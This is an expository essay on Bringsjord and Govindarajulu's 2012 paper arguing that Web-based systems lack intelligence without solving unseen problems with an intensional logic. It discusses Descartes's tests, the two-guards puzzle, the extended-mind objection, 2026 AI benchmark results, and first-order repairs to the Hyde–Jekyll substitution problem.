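# Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's "Given the Web, What Is Intelligence, Really?"

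## The paper, its authors and the question it asks

*Given the Web, What is Intelligence, Really?* (2012) is a philosophy paper by Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, two artificial intelligence researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI). It appeared in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, in a special issue on the philosophy of the World Wide Web. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that systems which draw their answers from the Web fall short of human-level intelligence unless they can also solve unseen problems. An unseen problem is one whose solution the solver has not been given and cannot look up. They also argue that solving such problems takes a formal logic that can handle statements about what people know, believe and intend.

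### The argument in outline

The logic in question is an intensional logic. Roughly, it keeps track of how people think of things as well as of the things themselves. An extensional logic tracks only the things. With those rough meanings in hand, and with one step added that the abstract leaves unspoken (number 4), the argument runs as follows:

1. Human-level intelligence, as the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes conceived it, requires the ability to solve unseen problems.
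2. Solving unseen problems requires a strong intensional logic.
3. Extensional systems can never capture the complexity of natural language.
4. Existing systems on the Web do not solve unseen problems.
5. So existing systems on the Web fall short of human-level intelligence.

The verdict on the Web depends only on Descartes's standard and the observation that Web systems do not meet it, so a reader could accept the verdict without caring about logic. An engineer can learn from the claims about logic what a machine would need to meet the standard.

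Even if extensional systems cannot capture natural language, this shows that problem solvers need an intensional logic only if solving unseen problems requires a full grasp of natural language. Some unseen problems plainly don't require it. A chess program doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, yet it regularly handles positions that nobody has played before. The argument therefore works best if "unseen problems" covers the whole open range of problems a person might face, many of which are posed in words and depend on what other people think. Descartes's standard is that broad, since he asked whether a machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artificial Intelligence*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu credit Descartes with essentially proposing the Turing test some three centuries before Turing.

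According to the abstract, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu support the claim about natural language in two ways. They revise arguments that other philosophers had made for intensional systems, and they add a mathematical argument of their own. In the new argument, they try to represent knowledge in first-order logic, the standard formal logic for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, including statements with "all" and "some". They make the representation more elaborate each time, but the attempts still end in inconsistency.

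### Extensional and intensional language

Suppose Anna believes that the man upstairs plays the trumpet. He is also her new dentist, whom she hasn't met yet. In the ordinary sense, Anna doesn't believe that her new dentist plays the trumpet, and she would be surprised to hear it. Yet "the man upstairs" and "Anna's new dentist" refer to the same person, and in most sentences it makes no difference which description we use. For example, if the man upstairs is forty, so is Anna's new dentist.

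A language is extensional if swapping two names for the same thing never changes whether a sentence is true, and intensional if it can, as with Anna's belief. The change is usually due to phrases like "knows that", "believes that" and "intends that". Philosophers call the states these phrases describe propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude that somebody takes towards a proposition. Arithmetic has no such phrases, so "12" can replace "7 + 5" in any true equation without making it false.

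Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) describe the contrast differently in *Learning Ex Nihilo*. In an extensional logic, whether a whole statement is true depends only on whether its parts are true. Anyone who knows that it is raining also knows that "it is not raining" is false. Statements about belief don't work this way. The earth is not flat, but that alone doesn't settle whether Anna believes it is. They consider extensional logic ideal for mathematics, which is why the textbooks teach it, but they object to using it for minds.

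"Intensional", with an s, is easily confused with "intention", with a t, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) distinguish the two in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Intensional language describes mental states such as belief, desire, perception and the intention to do something. Philosophers of mind also use the word "intentionality" for the fact that mental states are about something, as a belief that Melbourne is beautiful is about Melbourne.

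### Logicist AI

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu work in logicist AI, which builds programs that store knowledge as formulas in a formal logic and derive new conclusions by rules of inference. A person or another program can therefore check every step. Most machine learning instead adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit its training data. The *Publication List* of the RAIR Lab, their laboratory at RPI, shows the range of subjects to which they have applied the logical approach, including nuclear deterrence, economics, robot ethics and finding proofs in relativity theory.

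Before the 2012 paper, Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already built an intensional logic at the laboratory and applied it to the false-belief task, a test from child psychology. In the usual version, a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that another person has moved behind that someone's back. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish where the object is from where the person looking for it believes it is. So when Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argued that human-level intelligence needs an intensional logic, they were defending a tool that their own group was developing. This helps explain why two AI researchers care so much about the word "believes", though it doesn't count against their argument.

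*Learning Ex Nihilo* gives a later example of what Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want machines to do. A man named Robert arrives at a stone mansion for a black-tie dinner among strangers. Nobody tells him anything of substance. He concludes from the glasses, the Champagne and the staff that his hosts are wealthy and that they expect him to think so. The researchers wrote part of this scene in one of their logics and passed it to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. In under a second it derived statements up to "Robert believes that his host believes Robert believes that his host is wealthy". Any system that treats "believes" as an ordinary relation between a person and a fact has difficulty with such nested beliefs. However, the researchers supplied the prover's starting assumptions, so the program did not have to observe the room and work out what mattered.

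They also hold that an agent knows something only if it is true, the agent believes it, and the agent has a "cogent, expressible, surveyable justification" for the belief. They conclude that most of what AI researchers call learning, including deep learning, is not learning. This contested view dates from 2019, but it fits the attitude of the 2012 paper. Someone who holds it requires a machine to answer correctly, have an argument for the answer, and be able to produce that argument.

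### A philosophy of the Web

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu first presented the material as a talk, with its own examples, at the conference Philosophy and the Web in Thessaloniki on 5 October 2011. The article appeared on 16 July 2012. According to the journal's *Metaphilosophy Content Alert* (2012), it is on pages 464 to 479 of volume 43, issue 4, a special issue titled "Philoweb: Toward a Philosophy of the Web". Bringsjord is the first author, though some library records reverse the order of the names.

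Harry Halpin and Alexandre Monnin were the guest editors. Monnin had organised the first PhiloWeb conference, at the Sorbonne in 2010, and Halpin worked with the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the Web's technical standards. In the abstract of their introduction to the issue, *Toward a Philosophy of The Web*, Monnin and Halpin (2012) observed that the Web had begun as linked documents and was turning into "a universal platform for data and computation". They thought it was changing several philosophical concepts, including intelligence. They meant the issue to open a debate on whether these changes warranted a philosophy of the Web.

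Monnin and Halpin gave their own answer at more length in the opening chapter of *Philosophical Engineering* (2013), the book that grew out of the issue. They imagine a critic who points out that nobody needs a philosophy of automobiles or thermostats, and they reply that the Web, unlike a car, is built out of names. Every item on it has a URI (Uniform Resource Identifier), the kind of address that begins with "http". Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor, wanted to extend these names from pages to everything else, including people, companies and printed books. That was the plan for the Semantic Web, an extension of the Web in which programs could read and combine facts as well as display documents. Engineers were settling in technical standards how names attach to things, which is among the oldest questions in the philosophy of language. Berners-Lee called this "philosophical engineering",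 and the book takes its title from him.

Monnin and Halpin recount a dispute between Berners-Lee and Patrick Hayes, an AI researcher known for trying to put common-sense knowledge into first-order logic. Berners-Lee held that the designers of a naming system decide what its names refer to. Hayes answered that formal semantics, the mathematical theory of meaning, fixes what names can refer to, and that engineers must accept this.

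Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's subject is close to this dispute, because extensional and intensional languages differ in how they treat names. If two URIs name the same person, a program may safely swap one for the other in a record of that person's height. But the same swap in a record of what a journalist believes about that person may turn a true record into a false one. First-order logic is extensional, so if the 2012 argument is right, it bears directly on projects like Hayes's.

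The paper is also unusual in the collection because the editors expected the Web to change our idea of intelligence, whereas Bringsjord and Govindarajulu judged the Web by a standard from the seventeenth century. They wrote about machines, while the other contributors wrote mostly about people. Thomas Simpson, for instance, wrote about Google as a means of gaining knowledge, and Paul Smart wrote about the Web as an extension of the human mind. Smart (2017) later complained, in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, that philosophers writing about the Internet had looked almost exclusively at human cognition.

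Smart's article is also a good guide to the Web systems that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu had around them in 2011 and 2012. Google's PageRank method ordered search results by counting links, treating a page as more valuable if many people linked to it. Amazon and Netflix recommended products by collaborative filtering, which uses the choices of similar customers rather than an analysis of the products themselves. In both cases people had made the difficult judgements, and the program collected the links and choices that recorded them. IBM's question-answering system Watson was more ambitious and had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, though neither the talk's slides nor the paper's abstract mentions it.

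Smart draws nearly the opposite lesson from such cases. Human thinking relies heavily on tools and surroundings, so perhaps it is unfair to ask a machine to manage alone. Smart suggests that human users might be working parts of some systems' thinking, in the way that some philosophers count a notebook as part of a person's memory. If so, getting its answers from people would not by itself show that a system lacks intelligence. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could still ask what happens when the system faces a problem that none of those people has solved.

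### Reprint and reception

Wiley-Blackwell reprinted the paper as chapter 9 of *Philosophical Engineering*, beginning on page 134. The paperback came out on 27 December 2013, which is why many references give 2014. The book adds several pieces that were not in the special issue, including an interview with Berners-Lee.

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists four citations of "Given the Web, What Is Intelligence, Really?" That figure is probably too low, since a philosophy index is likely to miss papers at computer science conferences, where Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mostly cite it. Researchers outside their group occasionally list the paper as a reference but rarely discuss it.

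The group has regularly cited the paper for one point, that extensional systems fall into contradiction when they deal with knowledge and belief. In 2017, for example, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set out to automate the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle that can permit an act with a harmful side effect, provided among other things that the agent does not intend the harm. Two other teams had already programmed versions of the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord objected that both were extensional, and cited the 2012 paper for the problems this causes with states like intention. They cited it again to explain the design of their theorem prover, which isolates each statement about knowledge or belief before passing a problem to an ordinary first-order prover, so that the ordinary prover cannot substitute one name for another inside the statement.

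The group has described the result in different ways. In *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), its members wrote that they had "previously proved" that non-intensional systems cannot model even everyday knowledge, and gave the 2012 paper as an example. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord described the result more modestly that year, as a sequence of stronger and stronger first-order schemes for knowledge and belief that still end in inconsistency. A proof that no scheme can work would be a much bigger result.

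## Why finding an answer on the Web does not show intelligence

In the Thessaloniki talk, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu made their case with two examples. One is a "genius" who answers a famous logic puzzle by finding the solution on the Web. The other is someone who bakes a lasagna from an online recipe.

### The doors and the lasagna

In the usual version of the puzzle, a prisoner faces two doors, one leading to freedom and the other to death. A guard stands at each door. One guard always tells the truth and the other always lies, and both know where each door leads and which guard lies. The prisoner can't tell the guards apart and may ask one of them one question.

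The solution is to ask either guard, "Which door would the other guard say leads to freedom?", and then take the opposite door. Suppose freedom is on the left. The truthful guard reports that the liar would say "right", and the liar falsely claims that the truthful guard would say "right". Either way, the prisoner hears "right" and goes left. This works because the answer depends on both guards, and exactly one of them lies. If a written solution gave the question but omitted the instruction to take the opposite door, anyone who followed the guard's answer would die.

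Someone who looked up the solution and someone who worked it out will give the same answer to the original puzzle, but a small change can distinguish them. Suppose the two guards are of the same kind, either both truthful or both liars, and the prisoner doesn't know which. The guard's answer then involves either no lies or two, which cancel out, so he names the door to freedom. A prisoner who follows the looked-up instruction takes the other door. A prisoner who understood why the first solution worked can see that he should now take the door the guard names. The question "Which door would you say leads to freedom?" works in both versions, because a liar has to lie about his own lie and so names the right door.

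In the lasagna example, the cook looks up a method. The cook still has to make the dish, but the recipe already gives the layers, the temperature and the time. This example is less convincing than the one about the doors, because following a recipe takes some judgement and people learn most of what they can do from other people's instructions. Still, we can't tell from a good lasagna whether the cook could manage with a broken oven, or for a guest who can't eat wheat. To find out, we would have to change the conditions, as with the guards.

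### Descartes's two tests

Descartes had proposed something similar in Part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes at length. He imagined machines that looked and moved like human beings, and asked how we could tell that they were not human.

Descartes's first test is language. He allowed that a machine might speak, and might even ask what someone wanted or cry out that it was hurt when touched. But he thought it would never vary its speech to suit whatever people said to it, which even the dullest of us can do. The second test is action. A machine might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others, which would show that it had not acted from knowledge. Descartes called reason "a universal instrument which can serve for all contingencies". A machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each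 action, and he thought that no machine could in practice have enough of these arrangements for all the events of life.

Both tests rely on the fact that a machine has a limited stock of prepared responses, while life presents an unlimited variety of situations. The examiner should therefore look for situations that the stock doesn't cover. This seems to be how Bringsjord and Govindarajulu get from Descartes to the demand in *Given the Web, What is Intelligence, Really?* for "genuine problem solving on unseen problems". The Web is an enormous stock of responses that people have prepared, and adding more pages makes its gaps harder to find without closing them all.

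Their encyclopedia entry gives three examples. Children with no chess training would beat Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov, at a newly announced variant of chess that nobody had ever played. The second example is a question with made-up words: if I have 4 foos and 5 bars, and I get 3 bazes that are also foos, how many foos do I have? The answer is seven. The third is a request for IBM's Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment return relative to risk, over the last 60 days of trading. The answer changes daily, so someone has to calculate it.

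The foo question shows that an unseen problem does not have to be hard. But the entry containing the question is on the Web, so a program may have read it by now, and an examiner would do better to invent a new one.

### The objection from data

The talk raises the objection that data is "unusually effective", an idea that was familiar in computer science by 2011. In translation, for example, simple statistics drawn from a huge collection of texts had often done better than rules that linguists wrote by hand. The talk has Descartes reply by contrasting syntactic processing with resourcefulness.

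Syntactic processing means working on the form of symbols without regard to what they mean. This is an awkward complaint for researchers in logicist AI to make, because a theorem prover also works on the form of its formulas. The prover's rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, which makes it reliable but gives it no more grasp of meaning than a statistical program has.

Resourcefulness is the stronger part of the reply. A resourceful person can solve a problem when no ready-made solution fits, and an examiner can test for that without settling what goes on inside the test-taker.

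Descartes's point about numbers is a good response to the claim that a large enough collection of data will contain an answer for every situation. An objector might instead claim that a program can learn from many solved problems how to solve new ones, much as a student does, and Descartes's point has no force against that. Whether programs do learn this way is a question for experiment, and there was much less evidence in 2011 than there is now.

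### If the Web is part of the mind

Philosophers in the same collection raised another objection. According to the extended-mind hypothesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook.

Halpin, Clark and Wheeler (2010), in *Towards a Philosophy of the Web*, gave Otto a map on the Web instead. Otto is walking to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, a few minutes behind a woman named Inga. Inga finds the main entrance closed for construction and corrects the shared map, so Otto walks straight to the new entrance a block away. Halpin and colleagues conclude that the credit belongs to Otto, Inga and the map together. Smart (2012), in *The Web-Extended Mind*, printed just before Bringsjord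 and Govindarajulu's article, was more cautious and thought that the Web could sometimes be part of a mind's machinery, but that the Web of the time might not suit the role well.

On this view, it seems unfair to mark the "genius" down for using the Web. If the solution to the door puzzle had been in the person's memory, we would say they knew it, so why should it matter that it was on a server?

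It may not matter whether the solution is in the "genius's" head or on their phone, but looking it up still doesn't show intelligence. Someone who learned the solution by heart hasn't shown much intelligence either, and would die in the version with two guards of the same kind. The extended-mind view counts the phone as part of the thinker, but we can still ask whether that larger thinker can solve a problem whose solution it doesn't already contain.

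Halpin and colleagues think it plausible that the Web becomes part of someone's mind only if the person trusts it without reflection, as we trust our own memories. Such trust is fine for finding a museum, but in the changed door puzzle it is fatal unless the prisoner also checks whether the page is about the same guards.

The view makes the word "unseen" difficult to apply. Calling a problem unseen assumes that we can distinguish looking something up from remembering it, which is hard to do with today's language models.

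### New problems in 2026

A language model learns by predicting text, much of it from the Web, and can then answer questions without consulting the Web. So a problem that isn't on the Web may still not be entirely new, since the model may have learned a very similar one. It makes more sense to ask how far a problem is from anything with a known solution than to count only problems that resemble nothing the solver has met. No human being would pass that stricter test, and the changed door puzzle wouldn't qualify for it.

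Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and, as far as they knew, not publicly available. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to run programs. Each agent tried the whole set once with Web search and once without.

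| Agent | Solved with Web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, which would still be available to them with search turned off.

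The errors are more informative than the total scores. One problem was to find the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole releases information, in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper covers a similar case in five dimensions. With Web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. This is the same mistake the prisoner makes by taking the opposite door no matter who the guards are. Astra and Opus got the problem right. But on another problem, Opus made a similar mistake, using starting values from a published paper when the question specified different ones. It didn't make that mistake with search turned off.

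In several cases the researchers first marked Astra wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, so Astra can't have copied those answers from the experts. But a single run leaves room for luck, and some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, so the researchers could not rule out leaks.

They also graded only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, has 63 about deriving published results and 43 about what follows when the theoretical conditions change. It warns that matching numbers don't by themselves show that an argument is valid. This matters because a correct number doesn't provide the justification that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu require for knowledge.

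ARC-AGI-3 is a test with much less to look up. It is a set of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. It is similar to the unplayed chess variant, except that nobody explains the rules. People can solve all the games.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With an adapter that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with an adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with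 81.2%.

The gap between the setups is mostly due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. On the official leaderboard for that game, no frontier model had got past the first level. On the standard setup, a model is rather like Otto with his notebook, because it depends on having written down the right things. The adapter doesn't give the model the rules of any game, so the higher scores still come from solving unseen problems.

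Astra also wrote out the games' mechanics as compact logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated by this, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Logicists could take some satisfaction in it too, though Marcus added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

Mathematics provides the clearest case of a problem without a known solution. Suppose we have an infinite grid and keep each link between neighbouring points with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is small, the points that remain connected form only finite clusters. Above a critical value, *p*<sub>c</sub>, an infinite cluster appears. Mathematicians had long expected that there is no infinite cluster at exactly *p*<sub>c</sub>. They had proved this for two dimensions and for sufficiently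 high ones, but for decades they could not prove it for three. Chandra and colleagues list this among the open problems that AI agents have now solved. The proof covers every dimension from two upwards, and there is a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. This result therefore has the justification that the physics answers lacked.

### Two claims about retrieval

Retrieval here means producing an answer by finding it, or a recipe for it, in stored text. Retrieval alone doesn't amount to intelligence, whether the text is on the Web, in a notebook or in a model's memory. The changed door puzzle supports this claim, and so do the agents that applied five-dimensional formulas in four dimensions.

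The other claim is that systems built on the Web can't get beyond retrieval. The abstract of the 2012 paper makes a narrower claim about "existing systems", which was reasonable for the search engines of the time. The general claim is false, because models that learned largely from Web text have now solved problems whose solutions were not in that text. This doesn't show that the text alone was enough, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both the initial training and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards.

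Descartes thought reason should serve in every situation, so he asked for more than success at mathematics, physics and puzzle games. Marcus expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Chandra and colleagues found that current agents have poor taste in choosing problems. In their experience, agents are not good at finding a simpler but equally interesting problem when one proves too hard, as a good physicist does. The 2026 tests also had little to do with what other people know or believe, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think a solver needs an intensional logic to reason about such things.

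## The argument that natural language needs an intensional logic

A detective knows that Mr Hyde is guilty of murder, but she doesn't know that Hyde is also the respectable Dr Jekyll, who has just invited her to dinner. Will she try to arrest her host?

Most people can see that she won't, even if the problem is new to them. But a solver that swaps one name for the other will predict an arrest, because it will reason that the detective knows Hyde is guilty, that Hyde is Jekyll, and that she therefore knows Jekyll is guilty.

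Bringsjord and Govindarajulu use cases like this to connect unseen problems to intensional logic. People pose problems in natural language, which is full of words like "knows" and "believes". A solver has to represent what these words mean, and they think only an intensional logic can do this properly. In the abstract of *Given the Web, What is Intelligence, Really?*, they write that extensional systems "can never hope to capture" the complexity of natural language.

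The argument assumes that a solver's internal representations must resemble the language it understands. The researchers behind Episodic Logic, a formal language modelled on English, state this assumption in *Towards Adequate Knowledge and Natural Inference*. They "view language as a mirror of mind" and so expect human-level intelligence to need representations that reflect the expressive devices of human languages.

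### The contradiction

In 2017 the group restated the core of the argument in three papers, each with a five-line proof. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a killer who owns a knife, and *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* has the manager of a team. The same proof works for the detective, *d*:

1. Knows(*d*, guilty(hyde)): premise
2. not Knows(*d*, guilty(jekyll)): premise
3. hyde = jekyll: premise
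4. Knows(*d*, guilty(jekyll)): from 1 and 3, by substitution of equals
5. Contradiction: from 2 and 4

All three premises are true in the story, so the fault must be in the step to line 4. That step uses substitution of equals, the rule that if *a* = *b*, we may write *b* wherever we find *a*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* explains that this standard rule of classical logic gives results that seem invalid when we apply it to mental states.

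The step is hard to avoid in first-order logic. A predicate like Knows applies to things, so guilty(hyde) has to stand for a thing, such as the state of affairs in which Hyde is guilty. That makes "guilty" a function that takes a person and returns a state of affairs. A function always gives the same output for the same input, so if Hyde and Jekyll are the same person, guilty(hyde) and guilty(jekyll) are the same state of affairs.

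Students meet an even cruder scheme in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), where "knows" depends only on whether the known statement is true. This makes all true statements interchangeable, so if a character named Carla knows one truth, the computer proves that she knows every other truth.

The contradiction in the detective's case appears only because we included premise 2, which records something she doesn't know. Without it, the theory is consistent but still unsound, because it derives a falsehood from true premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) allow for this in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, where they write that more robust extensional schemes can still lead to inconsistency "or at least unsoundness".

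Some philosophers would reject premise 2 because they think a name contributes only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence. On this view, the detective does know that Jekyll is guilty, though she wouldn't put it that way. The usual support for premise 2 is Converse Disquotation, a principle set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*. Roughly, if someone understands a sentence and, on reflection, sincerely declines to accept it, they don't believe what it expresses. Giving up this principle removes the contradiction, but to predict what happens at dinner, a solver still needs to record the name under which the detective knows about the murder.

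### Blocking the substitution

In the group's own logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, the formula **K**(*d*, *t*, guilty(hyde)) means that the detective knows at time *t* that Hyde is guilty. This looks much like line 1, but **K** is an operator that attaches to a whole sentence, as "not" does, and the calculus doesn't allow substitution of equals inside **K**.

To enforce this, the group's theorem prover replaces each statement about knowledge with a single letter before passing it to the ordinary first-order prover, a technique called shadowing. "The detective knows that Hyde is guilty" becomes P, and "the detective knows that Jekyll is guilty" becomes Q. The first-order prover receives P, not-Q and hyde = jekyll, and can't derive a contradiction from them.

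Suppose the detective then finds Jekyll's diary and learns that he is Hyde. Under another rule of the calculus, agents know whatever follows from what they know, so she now knows that Jekyll is guilty. The calculus gives the right prediction both before and after the discovery.

This shows that an intensional operator is enough for the example, but not that one is necessary. The 2017 papers give only the simple proof and refer to the 2012 paper for stronger first-order schemes that also fail. But a claim about what extensional systems can never do has to hold against the best schemes anyone has devised, and there are several serious candidates.

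### Quoting sentences

One repair is to make knowledge a relation between a person and a sentence. We write Knows(*d*, "guilty(hyde)"), where the quotation marks form a name for the string of symbols between them. Although hyde = jekyll, the two names are different strings, so the substitution fails. According to *A sentential theory* (1992), philosophers very often describe quotation as the clearest case of a context that blocks substitution.

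Quotation brings a danger of its own. Suppose we adopt two principles about the detective:

- Whatever she knows is true.
- Whatever our theory can prove, she knows.

If the theory also contains some arithmetic, we can construct a sentence D that is true exactly when the detective doesn't know D. Suppose she knows D. Then D is true, so she doesn't know it, which is a contradiction. Therefore she doesn't know D. But then D is true, and we have proved it. By the second principle, she knows D, so the theory is inconsistent.

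David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960, and Montague derived a general result from it in 1963. That result strongly supports Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, because their calculus contains both principles. The calculus escapes the paradox because **K** attaches to sentences without naming them, so D can't be constructed in the usual way.

Weaker versions of quotation are consistent, though. We can limit the first principle to sentences that don't mention knowledge, but then we can no longer infer from "Anna knows that Ben knows it is raining" that Ben knows it is raining. We could restore such inferences with a series of predicates, Knows₁, Knows₂ and so on, each applying only to sentences about the levels below, although English uses the single word "knows" for every level.

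The operator has its own drawback. "Jekyll knows something that the detective doesn't" is ordinary English, but writing it in logic requires generalising over what people know. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the version of their calculus in the 2017 paper doesn't support generalising over formulas. They also warn that adding a predicate for provability takes care. If the standard is the full complexity of natural language, that version of the calculus also falls short.

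### Adding concepts

A different first-order repair builds on the logician Gottlob Frege's idea that two names for the same thing can present it in different ways. We add concepts to the things our theory covers. Let HYDE be the concept of Hyde and JEKYLL the concept of Jekyll, two different concepts of the same man. The detective knows Guilty(HYDE) but not Guilty(JEKYLL), where Guilty now takes a concept and returns a proposition.

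We can show that this is consistent by describing a tiny world in which it is all true. The world contains the detective, one man, two concepts of him, and two propositions, one for each concept. The detective stands in the knowing relation to the first proposition and to nothing else. Since everything we wanted to say is true of this world, our statements can't contradict each other. Substitution of equals still works everywhere, because HYDE and JEKYLL are not equal.

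AI researchers were working on this approach in the 1970s. It requires a second vocabulary for concepts, and axioms to connect each concept with its object. We also have to write down how the detective reasons with her concepts. The intensional calculus already covers this with its rules for **K**.

### Translating into possible worlds

The most common repair uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The detective knows something if it is true in every world that her evidence leaves open. In first-order notation, premise 1 becomes:

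For every *w*, if Open(*w*), then Guilty(hyde(*w*), *w*).

Here hyde(*w*) is whoever counts as Hyde in world *w*. In the actual world *a*, Hyde and Jekyll are the same man, so hyde(*a*) = jekyll(*a*). In another world that the detective can't rule out, they are different men and Jekyll is innocent. Hyde is guilty in both worlds, so she knows that Hyde is guilty, but she doesn't know that Jekyll is, since he is innocent in the second. The identity holds at *a*, but that doesn't justify replacing hyde(*w*) with jekyll(*w*) in other worlds.

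To handle beliefs about other people's beliefs, we replace Open with a separate relation between worlds for each person. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) uses a translation of this kind to examine an argument that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known. The students who proved that Carla knows everything also use possible worlds to repair "knows", and they do so within classical higher-order logic, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord class as extensional.

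This approach is standard in linguistics. In *Intensional anaphora*, Keshet and Abney (2024) explain that linguists often treat words like "believes" as generalising over worlds, much as "every" generalises over individuals. But the parallel fails for pronouns. If Anna merely believes that there is a burglar in the cellar, it is odd to continue "He is armed", as though there really were one. Keshet and Abney developed a new logic for such cases.

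Names are also a problem for the repair. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to the same person in every possible world where that person exists. If he was right, there is no possible world in which Hyde isn't Jekyll, so the repair has to include impossible worlds.

Mathematics causes a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* points out that someone might find it trivial that an equilateral triangle is equilateral but deny that it is trivial that it is equiangular. Possible worlds can't distinguish the two properties, because equilateral triangles are equiangular in every possible world. A possible-worlds account of knowledge also implies that everyone knows all the logical consequences of what they know, so anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them.

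*A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (2017) eases this last problem by sorting beliefs into levels. Suppose an agent believes that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that Sally's father is rich. It follows that Frank or Fred is rich, but the agent doesn't believe this at level 0, because reaching that conclusion requires considering each possible father in turn.

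Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds on the grounds that some conceptions of them are provably inconsistent. They define the meaning of their operators by rules of proof instead. Their objection may trouble a philosopher who wants to know what a possible world is, but it doesn't affect the detective example. That example needs only two labelled situations, and it can't be inconsistent for the same reason that the tiny world of concepts can't be.

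The calculus doesn't avoid the problem of people knowing too much either, because it has a rule that agents know whatever follows from their knowledge. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that human beings don't work this way, and suggest that the rule suits more deliberate agents such as organisations and nations.

### What "never" can mean

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu explain that theorem provers have reduced logics like theirs to first-order logic in two ways. One is to turn operators into predicates, which is fast but produces the detective's contradiction. The other, which works, is to write out the intensional logic's whole proof system in first-order logic, so that the prover carries out its rules one at a time. They call this method "accurate" but "excruciatingly slow".

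If the method is accurate, "never" is too strong. A first-order theory can describe the steps of any computer program, including the group's prover, so it can reproduce everything the prover derives.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could answer that first-order logic is then only a programming language, and that the intensional logic written in it is still what represents the meaning. This is a fair reply, but they would have to give up the claim that extensional systems are inadequate. The argument does establish that a system needs some way to distinguish knowing that Hyde is guilty from knowing that Jekyll is guilty. Quoted names, concepts, worlds and operators all provide one. An operator is often the most convenient, which matters a great deal to someone building a prover that has to finish in under a second.

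### Describing a language and building a system

The best description of a language need not be built into the people who speak it. Children speak grammatically for years before anyone teaches them the rules a linguist would use to describe their speech. An intensional logic might likewise be the best theory of what "believes" means, even if a person or a machine can use the word without containing such a logic.

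A system made of extensional parts can handle belief if the parts work together in the right way. The group's prover handles belief well, even though it runs on chips whose circuits are extensional. So the fact that a neural network only does arithmetic, which is also extensional, doesn't show that it can't handle belief.

A system does need the right distinctions somewhere. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) demonstrates this with memo, a programming language for modelling how people reason about one another. A sweet box contains a pencil, and a friend who hasn't looked inside has to guess the contents. The full language has a "thinks" statement, which gives the friend a separate version of the box with sweets in it, so the model correctly predicts that the friend will guess sweets. A reduced version, memo-junior, has no "thinks". It can at best give the friend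 direct access to the observer's information, so the model wrongly predicts that the friend will guess a pencil.

This supports Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's claim that expressive power is needed. However, memo handles the task with two variables and some probability, without a logic of belief.

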